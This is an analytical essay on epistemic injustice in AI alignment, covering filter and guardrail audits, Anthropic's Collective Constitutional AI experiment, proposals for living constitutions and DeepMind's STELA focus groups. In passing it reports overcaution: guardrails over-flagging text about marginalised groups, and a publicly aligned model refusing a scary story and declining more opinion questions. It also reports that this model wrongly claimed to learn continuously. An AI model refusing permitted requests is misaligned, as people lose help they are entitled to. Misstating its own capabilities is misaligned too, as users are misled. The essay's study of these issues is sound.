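# Community-Written Values and Guidelines for AI as a Remedy for Epistemic Injustice

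## Epistemic injustice and the ways outsiders can shape an AI model

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them on huge amounts of text and then steer them with rules, ratings and labels. The developers mostly choose those rules themselves or hire the people who do. Some projects have instead asked people outside the companies, often members of marginalised groups, to write a model's principles, the instructions for labelling its data, or the reference documents it draws on when it answers.

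Part of the reason is practical, because people who live with a particular kind of abuse tend to recognise it sooner than an engineer on another continent does. The other part is moral and comes from philosophy. In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, Miranda Fricker named the wrong done to a person in their capacity as a knower. She described two kinds, each tied to an everyday activity: telling other people things and making sense of one's own social life.

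Testimonial injustice happens when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility because of prejudice. *Epistemic Injustice or Epistemic Oppression?* (Catala, 2024) gives the example of a police officer who disbelieves a truthful Black witness because the witness is Black. Testimonial injustice can also affect a whole city. In 2013, the city council of Flint, Michigan, decided to draw the city's water from a polluted river. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) describes how the authorities kept dismissing residents who reported discoloured, foul-smelling water, until academic investigations found alarming levels of lead.

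Hermeneutical injustice concerns interpretation. People understand their lives through shared words, concepts and meanings, which Fricker calls hermeneutical resources. Powerful groups have done more to shape these resources, so someone from a less powerful group may go through something important and find no adequate concept for it. Fricker's main example is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the 1970s and left her job after a professor's persistent sexual advances. When Wood had to explain to an official why she had left, the experience had no name, and the available descriptions, such as harmless flirting, made it seem trivial. Wood then met other women with similar stories, and while they were planning a public meeting about it, someone suggested the term "sexual harassment".

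Kay and colleagues build on Fricker's account but note the objection that she gave too little credit in it to Black feminist scholars who had worked on similar ideas before her.

### Missing concepts and ignored ones

Marginalised people often have words for what happens to them, contrary to what Wood's case suggests, but other people will not use those words. The philosopher Kristie Dotson named this contributory injustice in *A Cautionary Tale* (2012). As Catala explains it, a non-dominant group has produced concepts for a significant part of its experience, such as "heteronormativity", but dominant groups refuse to take them into the mainstream. Gaile Pohlhaus described the hearer's side of the same failure in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012) and called it willful hermeneutical ignorance. It occurs when people in dominant positions refuse to acknowledge tools for understanding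 that grew out of marginalised people's experience, and so go on misunderstanding whole parts of the world.

Whether Fricker's theory already covered such cases depends on what "collective" resources are. Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, explains the dispute with Venn diagrams, but it can also be stated in set notation. Let H₁, H₂, …, Hₙ be the sets of concepts that the different groups in a society have. One critic, José Medina, took the collective resource to be the union of these sets, which includes any concept that at least one group has. Dotson and Rebecca Mason took Fricker to mean that there is only one set, on which everyone depends. On either reading, a gap in the collective resource means that nobody has the concept, including the affected group. Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, replied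 that the collective resource is what nearly everyone shares, which makes it the intersection, H₁ ∩ H₂ ∩ … ∩ Hₙ. A concept can then be in H₁ but not in the collective resource, so that members of group 1 understand themselves and each other but cannot make an employer or a jury understand them.

Fricker illustrates this with the children of Caribbean immigrants in post-war Britain. White Britons discussed the newcomers in terms of "acceptance" and "rejection". The immigrants and their children thought of themselves as British citizens, a status nobody had the right to grant or withhold. White Britons took a long time to pick up the idea of a black British citizen.

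The disagreement about blame is harder to resolve. Fricker holds that hermeneutical injustice is structural and has no individual perpetrator. She thinks a hearer who fails to understand is normally not at fault, though one who resists new meanings out of self-interest would be. Dotson and Pohlhaus treat the hearer's refusal to understand as central. Both kinds of hearer plausibly exist in AI development. A developer who has never encountered a community's concept and one who has read about it but left it out of the rules will produce much the same model, but the two cases need different remedies.

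When a community lacks a concept for its experience, its members need to meet, compare experiences and try out words, as Wood's group did. A questionnaire with ready-made options gives them little room for this. Other communities already have a concept that outsiders ignore, and may have explained it many times. For them, another workshop can amount to more unpaid teaching of the people who were not listening, which philosophers call epistemic exploitation. These communities need whoever writes the rules to accept their concept, and that depends more on power than on understanding.

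### Where values enter a language model

Developers build a model in stages, and someone's judgement about what is good or acceptable gets in at each of them.

The first is data filtering. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus, much of it from the web. Before pretraining, developers remove text they consider harmful or low quality. The simplest tool is a blocklist, which discards any text containing a listed word, whatever the context. Another is a classifier, a small model trained on examples labelled "toxic" or "not toxic". It scores each passage, and developers drop those above a threshold. The people who compiled the list or labelled the examples have therefore helped decide what the model can learn from.

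Labels and preference ratings come next. For a classifier, developers write an annotation guideline, which gives workers definitions and examples for choosing labels. For a chatbot, they commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two or more answers to the same prompt and say which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, usually so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers with a high r. Each answer gets a single r for all raters, so a minority who consistently judge differently cannot have a separate score. If eight raters in ten prefer A, the reward model learns to rank A first, and the other two raters only reduce the difference between A's score and B's.

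Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, stress how narrow the group behind such ratings can be. They cite the 2022 paper introducing OpenAI's use of RLHF for this purpose, in which the researchers wrote that they had aligned the model to "a specific human reference group for a specific application" and acknowledged that it reflected their own preferences as well as their labellers'. RLHF also tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives to a prompt, an effect called mode collapse, so views from outside the reference group become rarer in the model's output than in its pretraining data.

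A constitution states the values in sentences. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes the original method, which has two phases. In the first, the model answers a prompt meant to draw out harmful material. Developers then give it a principle, picked at random from a written list, and instruct it to criticise its answer using that principle and rewrite it. They train the model further on the rewritten answers. In the second phase, the model produces pairs of answers, and an AI model chooses the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human ratings of harmlessness, and the rest of the procedure resembles RLHF. The method is attractive for outsiders because a group can write twenty sentences far more easily than it can rate a hundred thousand answers. But a model interprets the principles, so if a community uses a word in a sense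 that is rare in the pretraining data, the model may well apply the principle in the more common sense.

Finally, values enter when the model is used. The company that runs a model can add standing instructions to the start of every conversation. It can also use retrieval, in which software searches a chosen collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the user's question. Neither method changes the model itself. A community can supply documents at little cost and correct them the next day, but the company can delete them just as quickly. Many companies also run a guardrail, a separate model that checks prompts and answers against a list of harms and blocks those it classes as unsafe.

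### An audit of filters and guardrails

Filters and guardrails are perhaps the entry points least visible to the public. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues audited both in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026). They took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers widely use for pretraining, and extracted sentences that mention a gender or a regional origin. They ran these sentences through four filters. Hatebase is a list of slurs, and Shutterstock is a list of sexual vocabulary used to build C4, a well-known training corpus. Dolma and HateBERT are classifiers for toxic and abusive language. They also audited three guardrails: Llama-Guard from Meta, Qwen3Guard from Alibaba, and MD-Judge from an academic safety benchmark.

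The table gives the percentage of sentences in each group that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase (filter) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Shutterstock (filter) | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Dolma (filter) | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT (filter) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama-Guard (guardrail) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
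| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

Shutterstock and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans much more often than mentions of the comparison groups. Llama-Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions and 6.5% for Western Europeans. The study concludes that all the filters over-flag marginalised groups, but its results don't fully support this. Hatebase flagged mentions of transgender people less often than mentions of cisgender people, and the two classifiers flagged both at nearly the same rate. Llama-Guard and MD-Judge also flagged sentences about non-binary people less often than sentences about men, though in one case only slightly.

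The percentages also need care because, by the study's description, they cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. That selection could produce part of the pattern. If a group's sentences mostly entered the sample through a list of sexual words, any guardrail sensitive to sexual content will flag many of them. The description also fits the figures badly. If every sentence had set off at least one filter, the four filters' rates would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to about 77%. The table is therefore safer to use as a comparison between groups in a selected sample than as an estimate of how much text about each group filters remove from training data. Stranisci and colleagues do cite some outside support. In a 2021 study of C4, Dodge and colleagues found that blocklists of this kind also suppress non-pornographic writing by queer people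 and sex educators.

Two linguistics students, a man and a woman, judged a sample of 500 sentences to test whether people would remove the same ones as the filters and guardrails. For each sentence, they decided whether to remove it and could describe any harm in keeping it or in deleting it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One flagged sentence they would have kept described film characters, among them a Black drag queen apparently modelled on the activist Sylvia Rivera. The sample deliberately over-represented sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these rates do not apply to flagged text in general. The students agreed on 85% of the decisions. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.46, because two people who both keep nearly everything will often agree by chance.

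The students' reasons may be more instructive than the rates. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as sexual commodities, and 22 for keeping because deletion would make sex workers less visible. One student wanted to keep an advertisement because "some sex worker could feel unrepresented". This is a guess about what a group would want, made by someone with no stated connection to it. Most filters also rely on such guesses, made earlier and with less record of the reasoning. The audit has a similar limit because it counts sentences that mention a group, whoever wrote them. It shows that marginalised people are at risk of disappearing as a subject, but it does not measure how much of their own speech, in their own concepts, the systems remove.

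Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers publish their word lists and flag rates by identity, and consult affected groups about how training corpora represent them.

### The case for participation, and for handing over control

Kay and colleagues offer a fuller argument for including such groups. All three listed a Google affiliation, so the argument comes at least partly from inside the industry. They first describe how generative AI can wrong people as knowers. A model may repeat prejudiced accounts from its training data, or a user may get it to fabricate them. It may also lack the concepts to portray a group properly, as in a set of AI-generated historical "selfies" in which Native Americans, Japanese warriors and Aztecs all smile broadly at the camera like modern Americans. And it may give some people worse information than others. When researchers asked GPT-3.5 about casualties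 in particular airstrikes, the numbers varied with the language of the question.

The argument then runs roughly as follows. Fricker held that the remedy for epistemic injustice lies partly in virtues of the hearer, such as noticing and correcting for one's own prejudice, and staying alert to the possibility that a speaker is struggling to express something real because they lack the concepts for it. Dominant groups have a particular duty to cultivate these virtues because they hold the power. AI developers are in that position. They cannot see from the inside what their shared concepts leave out, and when they alone write the rules for a model, they risk building the gap into it while believing their own view is neutral. So they should engage with the people affected, who can tell them what is missing. On this account, developers owe these people participation as a matter of justice, apart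 from any improvement it makes to the product.

The argument fits missing concepts well but is weaker for ignored ones. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that participation "may not be effective or even possible" in the case of willful hermeneutical ignorance. Hosting a workshop will not teach a developer who does not want to understand. They add that the AI industry has not meaningfully adopted participatory methods, and that epistemic justice requires more radical systemic change. Some of their proposals move toward such change, such as data sovereignty (a people's right to govern data about them or made by them) and public trusts that would look after shared data. Yet the core argument still leaves the developer to listen, learn and decide.

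Peter and Devlin start from that problem. They argue that models harm marginalised groups because of whom developers align them with, and that a more inclusive dataset still leaves that choice to developers. They draw on Michel Foucault's idea that power and knowledge sustain each other. A company with the money to train a model can decide which views it repeats, and the spread of those views makes the company's outlook seem normal. They write that inclusion controlled by the powerful "does not – and cannot – dislodge this power". They want to decentralise alignment by tying it to a specific use, letting conflicting values coexist, and giving affected people real agency.

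They develop this idea through two hypothetical cases. For a chatbot that advises voters, they favour a fairly centralised process in which parties, citizens and independent monitors agree on trusted sources, and the chatbot presents a range of reasonable positions drawn from them. If every party ran its own chatbot, voters might end up in echo chambers. For video game characters, they favour a decentralised process in which each community would train its own representation and license it to the studio, and could withdraw the licence if it disliked a storyline.

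Peter and Devlin, following a proposal by Kush Varshney, suggest using low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Much of a model consists of large matrices of numbers. LoRA leaves such a matrix W unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so that the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. A community could train and store this correction with far less computation and storage than a whole model needs, and it could keep the file, but it would still depend on somebody else's base model. Peter and Devlin say that only rigorous testing can show whether such a correction makes up for biases from pretraining. There is reason to doubt that it can when a filter has removed most of the relevant text beforehand.

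The paper acknowledges other difficulties. Many communities lack the time, money or expertise to train even a LoRA matrix. A compressed "community representation" can become a stereotype, particularly for people who belong to several groups at once. And if each community's values are valid on their own terms, a group that advocates violence could claim the same protection, so studios might still have to moderate the results. Because both of its cases are fictional, the paper makes an argument about who should have control but offers no evidence that giving communities control produces a better model.

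### Five questions for a community-written guideline

The philosophy and the engineering together suggest what to ask of any project that invites a community to shape a model.

1. Who set the agenda? A developer can invite comments on a list of principles after deciding what the system is for, which harms count and whether to build it at all. People who join at that point can improve the answers but have no say over the questions. Sherry Arnstein's "ladder" of citizen participation, from 1969, ranks arrangements by how much power of this kind citizens hold.

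2. Who wrote the final text? Between a discussion and a usable constitution or guideline somebody merges, shortens and rewords. If researchers do this alone, their own concepts can return at the last step without anyone intending it.

3. Did the community's concepts survive in its own terms? A group may describe a specific kind of abuse, with its own name and history, and find it in the guideline as "offensive content". That is contributory injustice on a small scale, and it can happen in a project that everyone involved regards as a success.

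4. Did a model's behaviour measurably change? A document that no developer trains on or supplies to a model leaves the model as it was. Evidence of change requires a comparison with a similar model that did not have the community's contribution, on a test that bears on the community's concern. A general benchmark may show no difference when the people affected would see one at once, or the reverse.

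5. Can the community revise, withdraw or refuse? Concepts change, and a list of terms that was accurate three years ago may now embarrass the people who wrote it. Withdrawal is easy for a document in a retrieval collection and very hard for text that has gone into a model's training. Refusal matters because sharing is not always in a group's interest. Fricker cites the writer Alice Walker, whose parents, in the segregated American South, taught their children to see white people as morally stunted and to regard their conduct much like the weather. It was a sound way of understanding their situation, and they had good reason to keep it to themselves.

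## Collective Constitutional AI: principles chosen by a vote of the US public

In 2023, Anthropic trained a language model on a constitution chosen by members of the American public. It ran the experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation that develops ways for the public to influence technology. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the method in full in *Collective Constitutional AI* and believe that nobody had previously fine-tuned a language model on principles collected from the public. Anthropic's employees had written the existing constitution for its own model, Claude. The company's blog post announcing the results, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), gives this "outsized role" of developers as the reason for consulting the public.

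The two organisations recruited a representative sample of US adults as a manageable first step, rather than focusing on marginalised communities. They had also considered recruiting through groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning. The experiment is a useful contrast to projects that start from one community because it shows what can happen to a minority's concepts when everybody votes.

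### Voters and statements

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and geography, but its tools did not let the researchers match for race. They admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months, because people in pilots without this screen had submitted confused or off-topic text. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the screen required much more than having heard of ChatGPT, and requiring only that would still have excluded two in five adults. The screen therefore excluded the people who knew least about the technology from deciding how it should treat them.

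Participants used Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass/unsure" on short statements and can add their own for others to vote on. In this experiment, participants could not discuss the statements, and each person had to vote on 30 before adding one. The researchers supplied 21 seed statements as examples. They based seven on Anthropic's existing constitution and wrote the others, including "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities", to cover a range of opinions.

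Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic. It removed duplicates, hateful or irrelevant statements, nonsense, and statements too badly phrased to understand. It also removed requests that a constitution could not carry out, such as having the AI report illegal activity. That left 275 statements, about a quarter of the total. Many of the removals may have been harmless, but a rule against bad phrasing could exclude someone in Carmita Wood's position, who has had an important experience and has no settled words for it. A moderator with only one anonymous line of text could not ask her what she meant.

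### How group-aware consensus works

Next, the researchers had to choose among the 275 statements. With a simple majority rule, a large bloc could outvote a smaller one every time, so they used group-aware consensus (GAC), a score that Polis's developers designed to prevent this.

Polis groups participants by how they voted. It uses principal component analysis to place each person on a two-dimensional map that preserves as much of the variation between voters as possible, then uses k-means clustering to group nearby points. Huang and colleagues report two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people. The total of 1,094 is 92 more than the sample of 1,002, and they do not explain the difference. According to a caption in Anthropic's post, its version of the same figure uses raw data from before invalid participants were removed. This likely explains the difference, but the final size of each group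 remains unclear. The vote count is also inconsistent with the sample, since 38,252 votes from 1,002 voters would average 38 each, but both accounts give an average of 34, which implies about 1,125 voters.

For a statement s and a set of opinion groups G, the score is

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), taken over every group g in G.

P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group g votes "agree" on s. With two groups, the score is the product of the two groups' probabilities and can range from 0 to 1. In the experiment, the lowest score was 0.04, the median 0.70 and the highest 0.96.

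The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. This put the cut-off score at 0.723, which excluded more than half the statements. They matched the number of ideas because they had not modified the training method and thought it more likely to work on a document similar to Anthropic's in length and density.

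If both groups agree at the same rate, that rate has to be at least about 85% for a statement to pass, since 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.723. The score protects the smaller opinion group. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it scores only 0.57 and fails, even though about 83% of all participants support it, given the published group sizes.

A "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree" because the formula counts only agreement. Suppose a community proposes a principle that uses one of its own terms. If 30% of each of the two opinion groups pass because they don't know the term, and everyone else agrees, the score is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the principle fails even though nobody disagreed with it.

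Huang and colleagues also measured polarisation, and by that measure the same statement would look uncontroversial. They subtracted the gap between the shares of agree and disagree votes from 1, then multiplied the result by the share of votes that were not passes. For this statement, that gives (1 − 0.7) × 0.7 = 0.21, slightly below the median of 0.23 for all statements. They did not analyse which statements drew passes, so nobody knows how many failed because of an unfamiliar word.

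A statement can also pass even though a small group rejects it. Suppose 60 of the 708 people in the larger group belong to the same minority and disagree with a statement because they find it demeaning, while all other participants agree with it. The larger group's agreement rate is 648/708, or about 0.92, and the smaller group's is 1. The statement scores about 0.92, close to the highest score in the experiment, and passes easily. If Polis had put those 60 people in an opinion group of their own, that group's agreement rate and the whole score would have been 0.

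But Polis groups people by the main disagreements across all the statements. A social group of 60 people who object to one or two statements but otherwise vote like their neighbours will stay in their neighbours' opinion group. They cannot block a statement on their own, as a whole opinion group can. Their objection would also be hard to notice in the data, because the 38,252 votes come to at most 139 per statement on average, and a group of 60 would have cast about eight of those.

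In her reply to her critics, Fricker defined the collective hermeneutical resource as the concepts that different groups share. A high GAC cut-off similarly selects the statements that nearly everyone in both opinion groups understands well enough to support. A statement that relies on a concept known only inside one community is unlikely to be selected, even though no voter has disbelieved or dismissed anybody. Fricker's structural account describes this outcome better than Dotson's, which depends on a refusal to understand.

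### What got into the constitution

Three researchers independently merged the successful statements that expressed the same idea, then settled their differences by consensus. The team rewrote each result as an instruction for comparing two answers, usually beginning "Choose the response that". For example, one participant wrote "Never sexually harass". A moderator expanded this to "The AI should never sexually harass users", and the final principle was to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". The final wording makes the users' own view the test, which the participant had not specified. About half a century after Wood's group settled on the phrase "sexual harassment", it was familiar enough for the statement to win the required support in both opinion groups.

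Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the Public constitution's 75 principles beside the 58 written by Anthropic employees. By the researchers' count, the two lists share roughly half their concepts. The public's list puts more weight on objectivity and impartiality and more often describes behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

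It also has a principle on disability, which is to choose the response "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". None of Anthropic's 58 principles mentions disability. The researchers merged three public statements into this principle, none of which was a seed. This principle is the best reply to the worry about unfamiliar terms because it shows that a minority's concern can win broad support when someone puts it in common words.

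The strength of this reply depends on whether common words can convey what specialized terms do. Voters who would pass on the statement "The AI should not be heteronormative" might well agree that it should not assume everyone is straight. The second version covers much of what a chatbot might do wrong, but it omits the idea that heterosexuality is a norm built into institutions as well as an assumption people make. It is also unclear whether disabled people wrote the three statements. The researchers identified participants only by random numbers and, citing privacy and the risk of speaking for particular groups, did not break down the results by demographic group.

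The seed statement about prioritising marginalised communities is not among the 75 principles or the examples of rejected statements in the paper's appendices. It most likely fell below the cut-off, since the moderators had little reason to remove an example that the researchers had written. A seed about rectifying historical injustices is also missing from both lists. The voters evidently supported equal treatment, since principles about equality passed, including one about "treating everyone equally well", but there is no sign that they supported giving priority to people who have been treated worse.

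The public's list also lacks some principles that Anthropic's has. Four of Anthropic's principles concern people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. The seed statements included one in favour of respecting non-Western perspectives, but none of the public's 75 principles is about this. Another of Anthropic's principles is to prefer responses with fewer "microaggressions", a term that the Black psychiatrist Chester Pierce coined in 1970. A small group of employees had therefore adopted a concept from a marginalised community, and the public's list does not contain it. Letting the general public choose the principles instead of a company does not necessarily bring in more of what minorities know.

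The seeds may have influenced the result more than Huang and colleagues think. They consider it unlikely that 21 seeds among 275 statements made a material difference, but at least nine of the seeds reappear in the Public constitution, some almost word for word, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's list. Anthropic cites one of them, the principle on "human rights to freedom, universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination", as an example of overlap between the public's values and its own, although the voters were endorsing a statement that the researchers had supplied.

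### Training and testing the models

Anthropic trained two small models using the Constitutional AI method, one on the Public constitution and one on the company's own, which the researchers call the Standard constitution. Everything else was the same, including the data, the prompts, the number of training steps and the random seeds. This is a much better comparison than most participatory projects can make.

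The table gives four of the results. MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. For the other two rows, paid raters talked to two models at once and chose the better response at each turn. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, which are best known from chess, and set the score of an existing model, Claude Instant 1.2, to 0.

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
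|---|---|---|
| MMLU (% correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| GSM8K (% correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The first three rows show no real difference. Anthropic's post reports no significant difference in the fourth row either, but Huang and colleagues call its 22-point gap "only just statistically significant". Their table also labels the row "harmfulness", which would reverse its meaning. If the text is right and the label is wrong, raters found the model with the Standard constitution slightly more harmless.

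The main result comes from the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The Public model had a lower bias score than the Standard model on all nine dimensions: age, disability status, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. Anthropic described the difference as clear but small. The Public model scored lower than Claude Instant 1.2 on six of the nine dimensions.

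Disability status and physical appearance showed especially large reductions. The researchers suggest that the emphasis on accessibility may explain the reduction for disability status. This is plausible, but none of the 75 principles mentions physical appearance, so something else must have produced at least that reduction. If training draws on all the principles equally often, the disability principle comes up only once in 75 draws on average. Few of the prompts may have been relevant to it, too. Anthropic used the same prompts for both constitutions and later called this "likely a mistake", because some public principles may have had no relevant prompts.

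Perhaps the many principles about impartiality account for most of the Public model's lower bias on BBQ. A model that has learned to avoid taking sides is more likely to answer that it cannot tell who did something, and BBQ rewards that answer whichever group the question mentions. The Public model also declined to answer more often on OpinionQA, a test built from opinion surveys. Its answers matched those of Americans slightly less well, by two to three percentage points, in every political group from very liberal to very conservative.

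The constitution's effect is easier to see in some individual answers. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained why it was real, while the Standard model replied that it had no view on controversial claims. One of the public's principles favours the "least scary" response, and the Public model refused a request for a very scary story. Another favours responses that indicate learning from mistakes, presumably because voters wanted a model that improves. But when asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model wrongly said that it was designed to learn continuously, while the Standard model correctly said that it could not. Two of the researchers wrote prompts specifically to bring out such differences, so the examples don't show how often they occur.

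This is reasonable evidence that a publicly chosen constitution can change a model, although the comparison used only one finished model for each constitution. The evidence that it served any particular minority is weaker. None of the tests involved asking disabled people whether the answers had become more useful to them, and Huang and colleagues say they had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. Anthropic also admitted that its team might not have managed the training without close help from the method's inventors. Any community outside a laboratory would have found it even harder in 2023.

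### Keeping minority views in the text

Huang and colleagues mention that, instead of applying a strict cut-off, they could have kept every statement and weighted it by its GAC score during training. The principle with the unfamiliar term (0.49) would then have been included in training, with about half the weight of the one that 60 people found demeaning (0.92).

Another option is to change who votes. In a December 2023 policy memo, Anthropic suggested using the method for models tailored to specific communities, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* later adapted it for small groups. Members of these groups may be familiar with a term that puzzles a national sample.

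*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the disagreement in the constitutions of national AI models, with Denmark as the example. Citizens could propose and challenge provisions at any time, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide on them. Each provision would have one of three statuses.

- *Settled* provisions are those on which deliberation has produced agreement. Most of the constitution should be settled, including its commitments to human rights.
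- *Contested* provisions record a main formulation and one or more minority formulations, with a note of who advanced each and why. The minority text has the same standing as the main text.
- *Underdetermined* provisions deliberately leave a question open until someone interprets or deploys the model, for instance where the laws of two countries conflict.

A provision gets contested status only if someone shows that the disagreement over it persists after informed discussion, belongs to a constituency rather than scattered individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. Beltoft and colleagues leave open what a model should do with a contested provision. The model could present several reasonable positions, follow the main formulation except where a deployment calls for a minority one, or hand the decision to a human.

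This would help the 60 objectors, whose objection could be recorded even if they didn't form an opinion group in the statistics. If people passed on the unfamiliar term only because they didn't know it, discussion might teach it to them, and the provision could become settled. If they understood the explanation and still would not accept the concept, the remedy would be contested status. But whoever proposes that status has to prove it is warranted, and the committee that rules on the claim may share the majority's outlook.

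Beltoft and colleagues also want the body that drafts the main text to draft the minority formulations, because they fear that a separate body would write them less well. That protects the quality of the drafting, but it lets people outside a community put its concept into words, and the original meaning is easiest to lose at that stage.

The only test of the procedure was a simulation with 1,000 artificial citizens and a committee of 50. Developers held half the committee seats, and the simulation assumed that all of them acted in good faith. Bad actors among the citizens could propose harmful provisions, a strategy called capture, or flood the committee with false claims of disagreement, a strategy called dilution. A run counted as a success if at least 90% of the provisions in the constitution were harmless. At least 95% of runs succeeded with up to 55% bad actors under capture, 65% under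 a mixture of the two strategies, and 80% under dilution.

The honest developers account for much of this. With at least 75% bad actors and the mixed strategy, the median share of harmless provisions was 100% when developers held three-quarters of the seats, 58% when they held half and 0% when they held a quarter. These figures assume that developers are honest, which communities that distrust them would dispute.

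The simulation also reveals little about minorities, because its citizens belong to no social groups and the program marks provisions as genuinely disputed with a probability of 15%. Honest committee members recognise a genuine dispute nine times out of ten, so the model doesn't include the willful hermeneutical ignorance that Pohlhaus described. Even so, with no bad actors, the committee granted only 82% of the genuine claims of disagreement, mainly because it could not keep up with its queue. Under dilution the average fell to 46%. A community's real objection might therefore fail because of the backlog, even if nobody on the committee opposed it.

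### Selecting principles without a vote

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, January 2026) introduces Grounded Constitutional AI, a method that replaces most of the voting and editing with software. It is designed to handle input from potentially millions of people. Half of its principles come from the reasons annotators gave for preferring one AI answer to another, and the other half come from a survey in which people described in their own words how an AI should behave.

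A language model first splits each person's survey answers into separate principles. A second model converts each principle into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that similar meanings lie close together. The software groups these vectors by proportionally fair clustering, which aims to keep different sets of values represented, down to clusters of about three statements. The language model then summarises the five statements nearest the centre of each cluster. The software ranks the clusters by how close together their statements are and keeps the highest-ranked. In the experiment, the constitution included only five principles from the survey.

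So the method still selects by centrality, first within each cluster and then in the ranking. Its one advantage over GAC for a small community is that it does not rank a cluster lower for being small. Three people who phrase a concern in the same way could outrank a hundred who phrase theirs differently. But the ranking uses similar wording as a sign of consensus. People who are still looking for a name for their experience, as Wood's group was, will each describe it differently, so their cluster will rank low. Fair clustering also does not guarantee that a minority's cluster will make the final selection.

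Using a language model to rewrite what people submit is a further risk. Bell and colleagues do this partly because people write informally and idiomatically, but those idioms may carry the concept a community wants to convey. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* warns that language models "tend to compress the world's moral diversity" when they process public input.

Bell and colleagues compared their constitution with one that a language model had inferred from annotators' choices alone. Of 51 people who saw both, 41 personally preferred the new one. They also trained a small model on each constitution. The two models scored almost identically on BBQ, but when researchers read their answers to 100 deliberately provocative prompts, they found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of answers from the model trained on the new constitution and 37% from the other. BBQ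 can evidently miss a difference that is obvious from reading the answers, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the BBQ results in the 2023 experiment either.

Bell and colleagues stress that their method produces only candidate principles. The people whose views it summarises have never seen the finished wording, so its scores do not measure their support for it, and developers should ask them to discuss and ratify the result. A ratifying vote would need rules for how much agreement is enough and how to treat people who pass on a principle because they don't know a word in it.

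## STELA: rules drawn from focus groups with four marginalised groups

In a focus group, somebody who uses an unfamiliar word can explain it before the others judge it, which the voters in Anthropic's experiment could not do. Google DeepMind had already tried the format between December 2022 and March 2023, with people from four historically marginalised groups in the United States. In *STELA* (short for "SocioTEchnical Language agent Alignment"), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) describe how they turned these conversations into rules for chatbots. They say that earlier participatory work on alignment had not explicitly centred marginalised communities. Shakir Mohamed, who helped write *STELA*, later joined Kay and colleagues in arguing that developers owe such communities participation as a matter of justice.

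The team recruited 44 people: 12 women, 9 Latina/o/x people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. Each received $150 for about half an hour of preparation and one 90-minute video session. There were eight sessions, two for each group. Before the session, participants read several short dialogues between a user and a chatbot and rated how appropriate the chatbot's answers were on a seven-point scale. In the session, they discussed each dialogue with a professional moderator and then rated it again in private. They did not have to agree.

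### Who chose the dialogues

The researchers generated the dialogues, and participants never talked to the chatbot. The researchers started from toxic speech because it was a priority in product policy and AI safety. They recruited four experts on identity-based harm, from backgrounds such as journalism and civil rights law, who listed common kinds of abuse against each group. One theme was calling Latina/o/x people "illegals".

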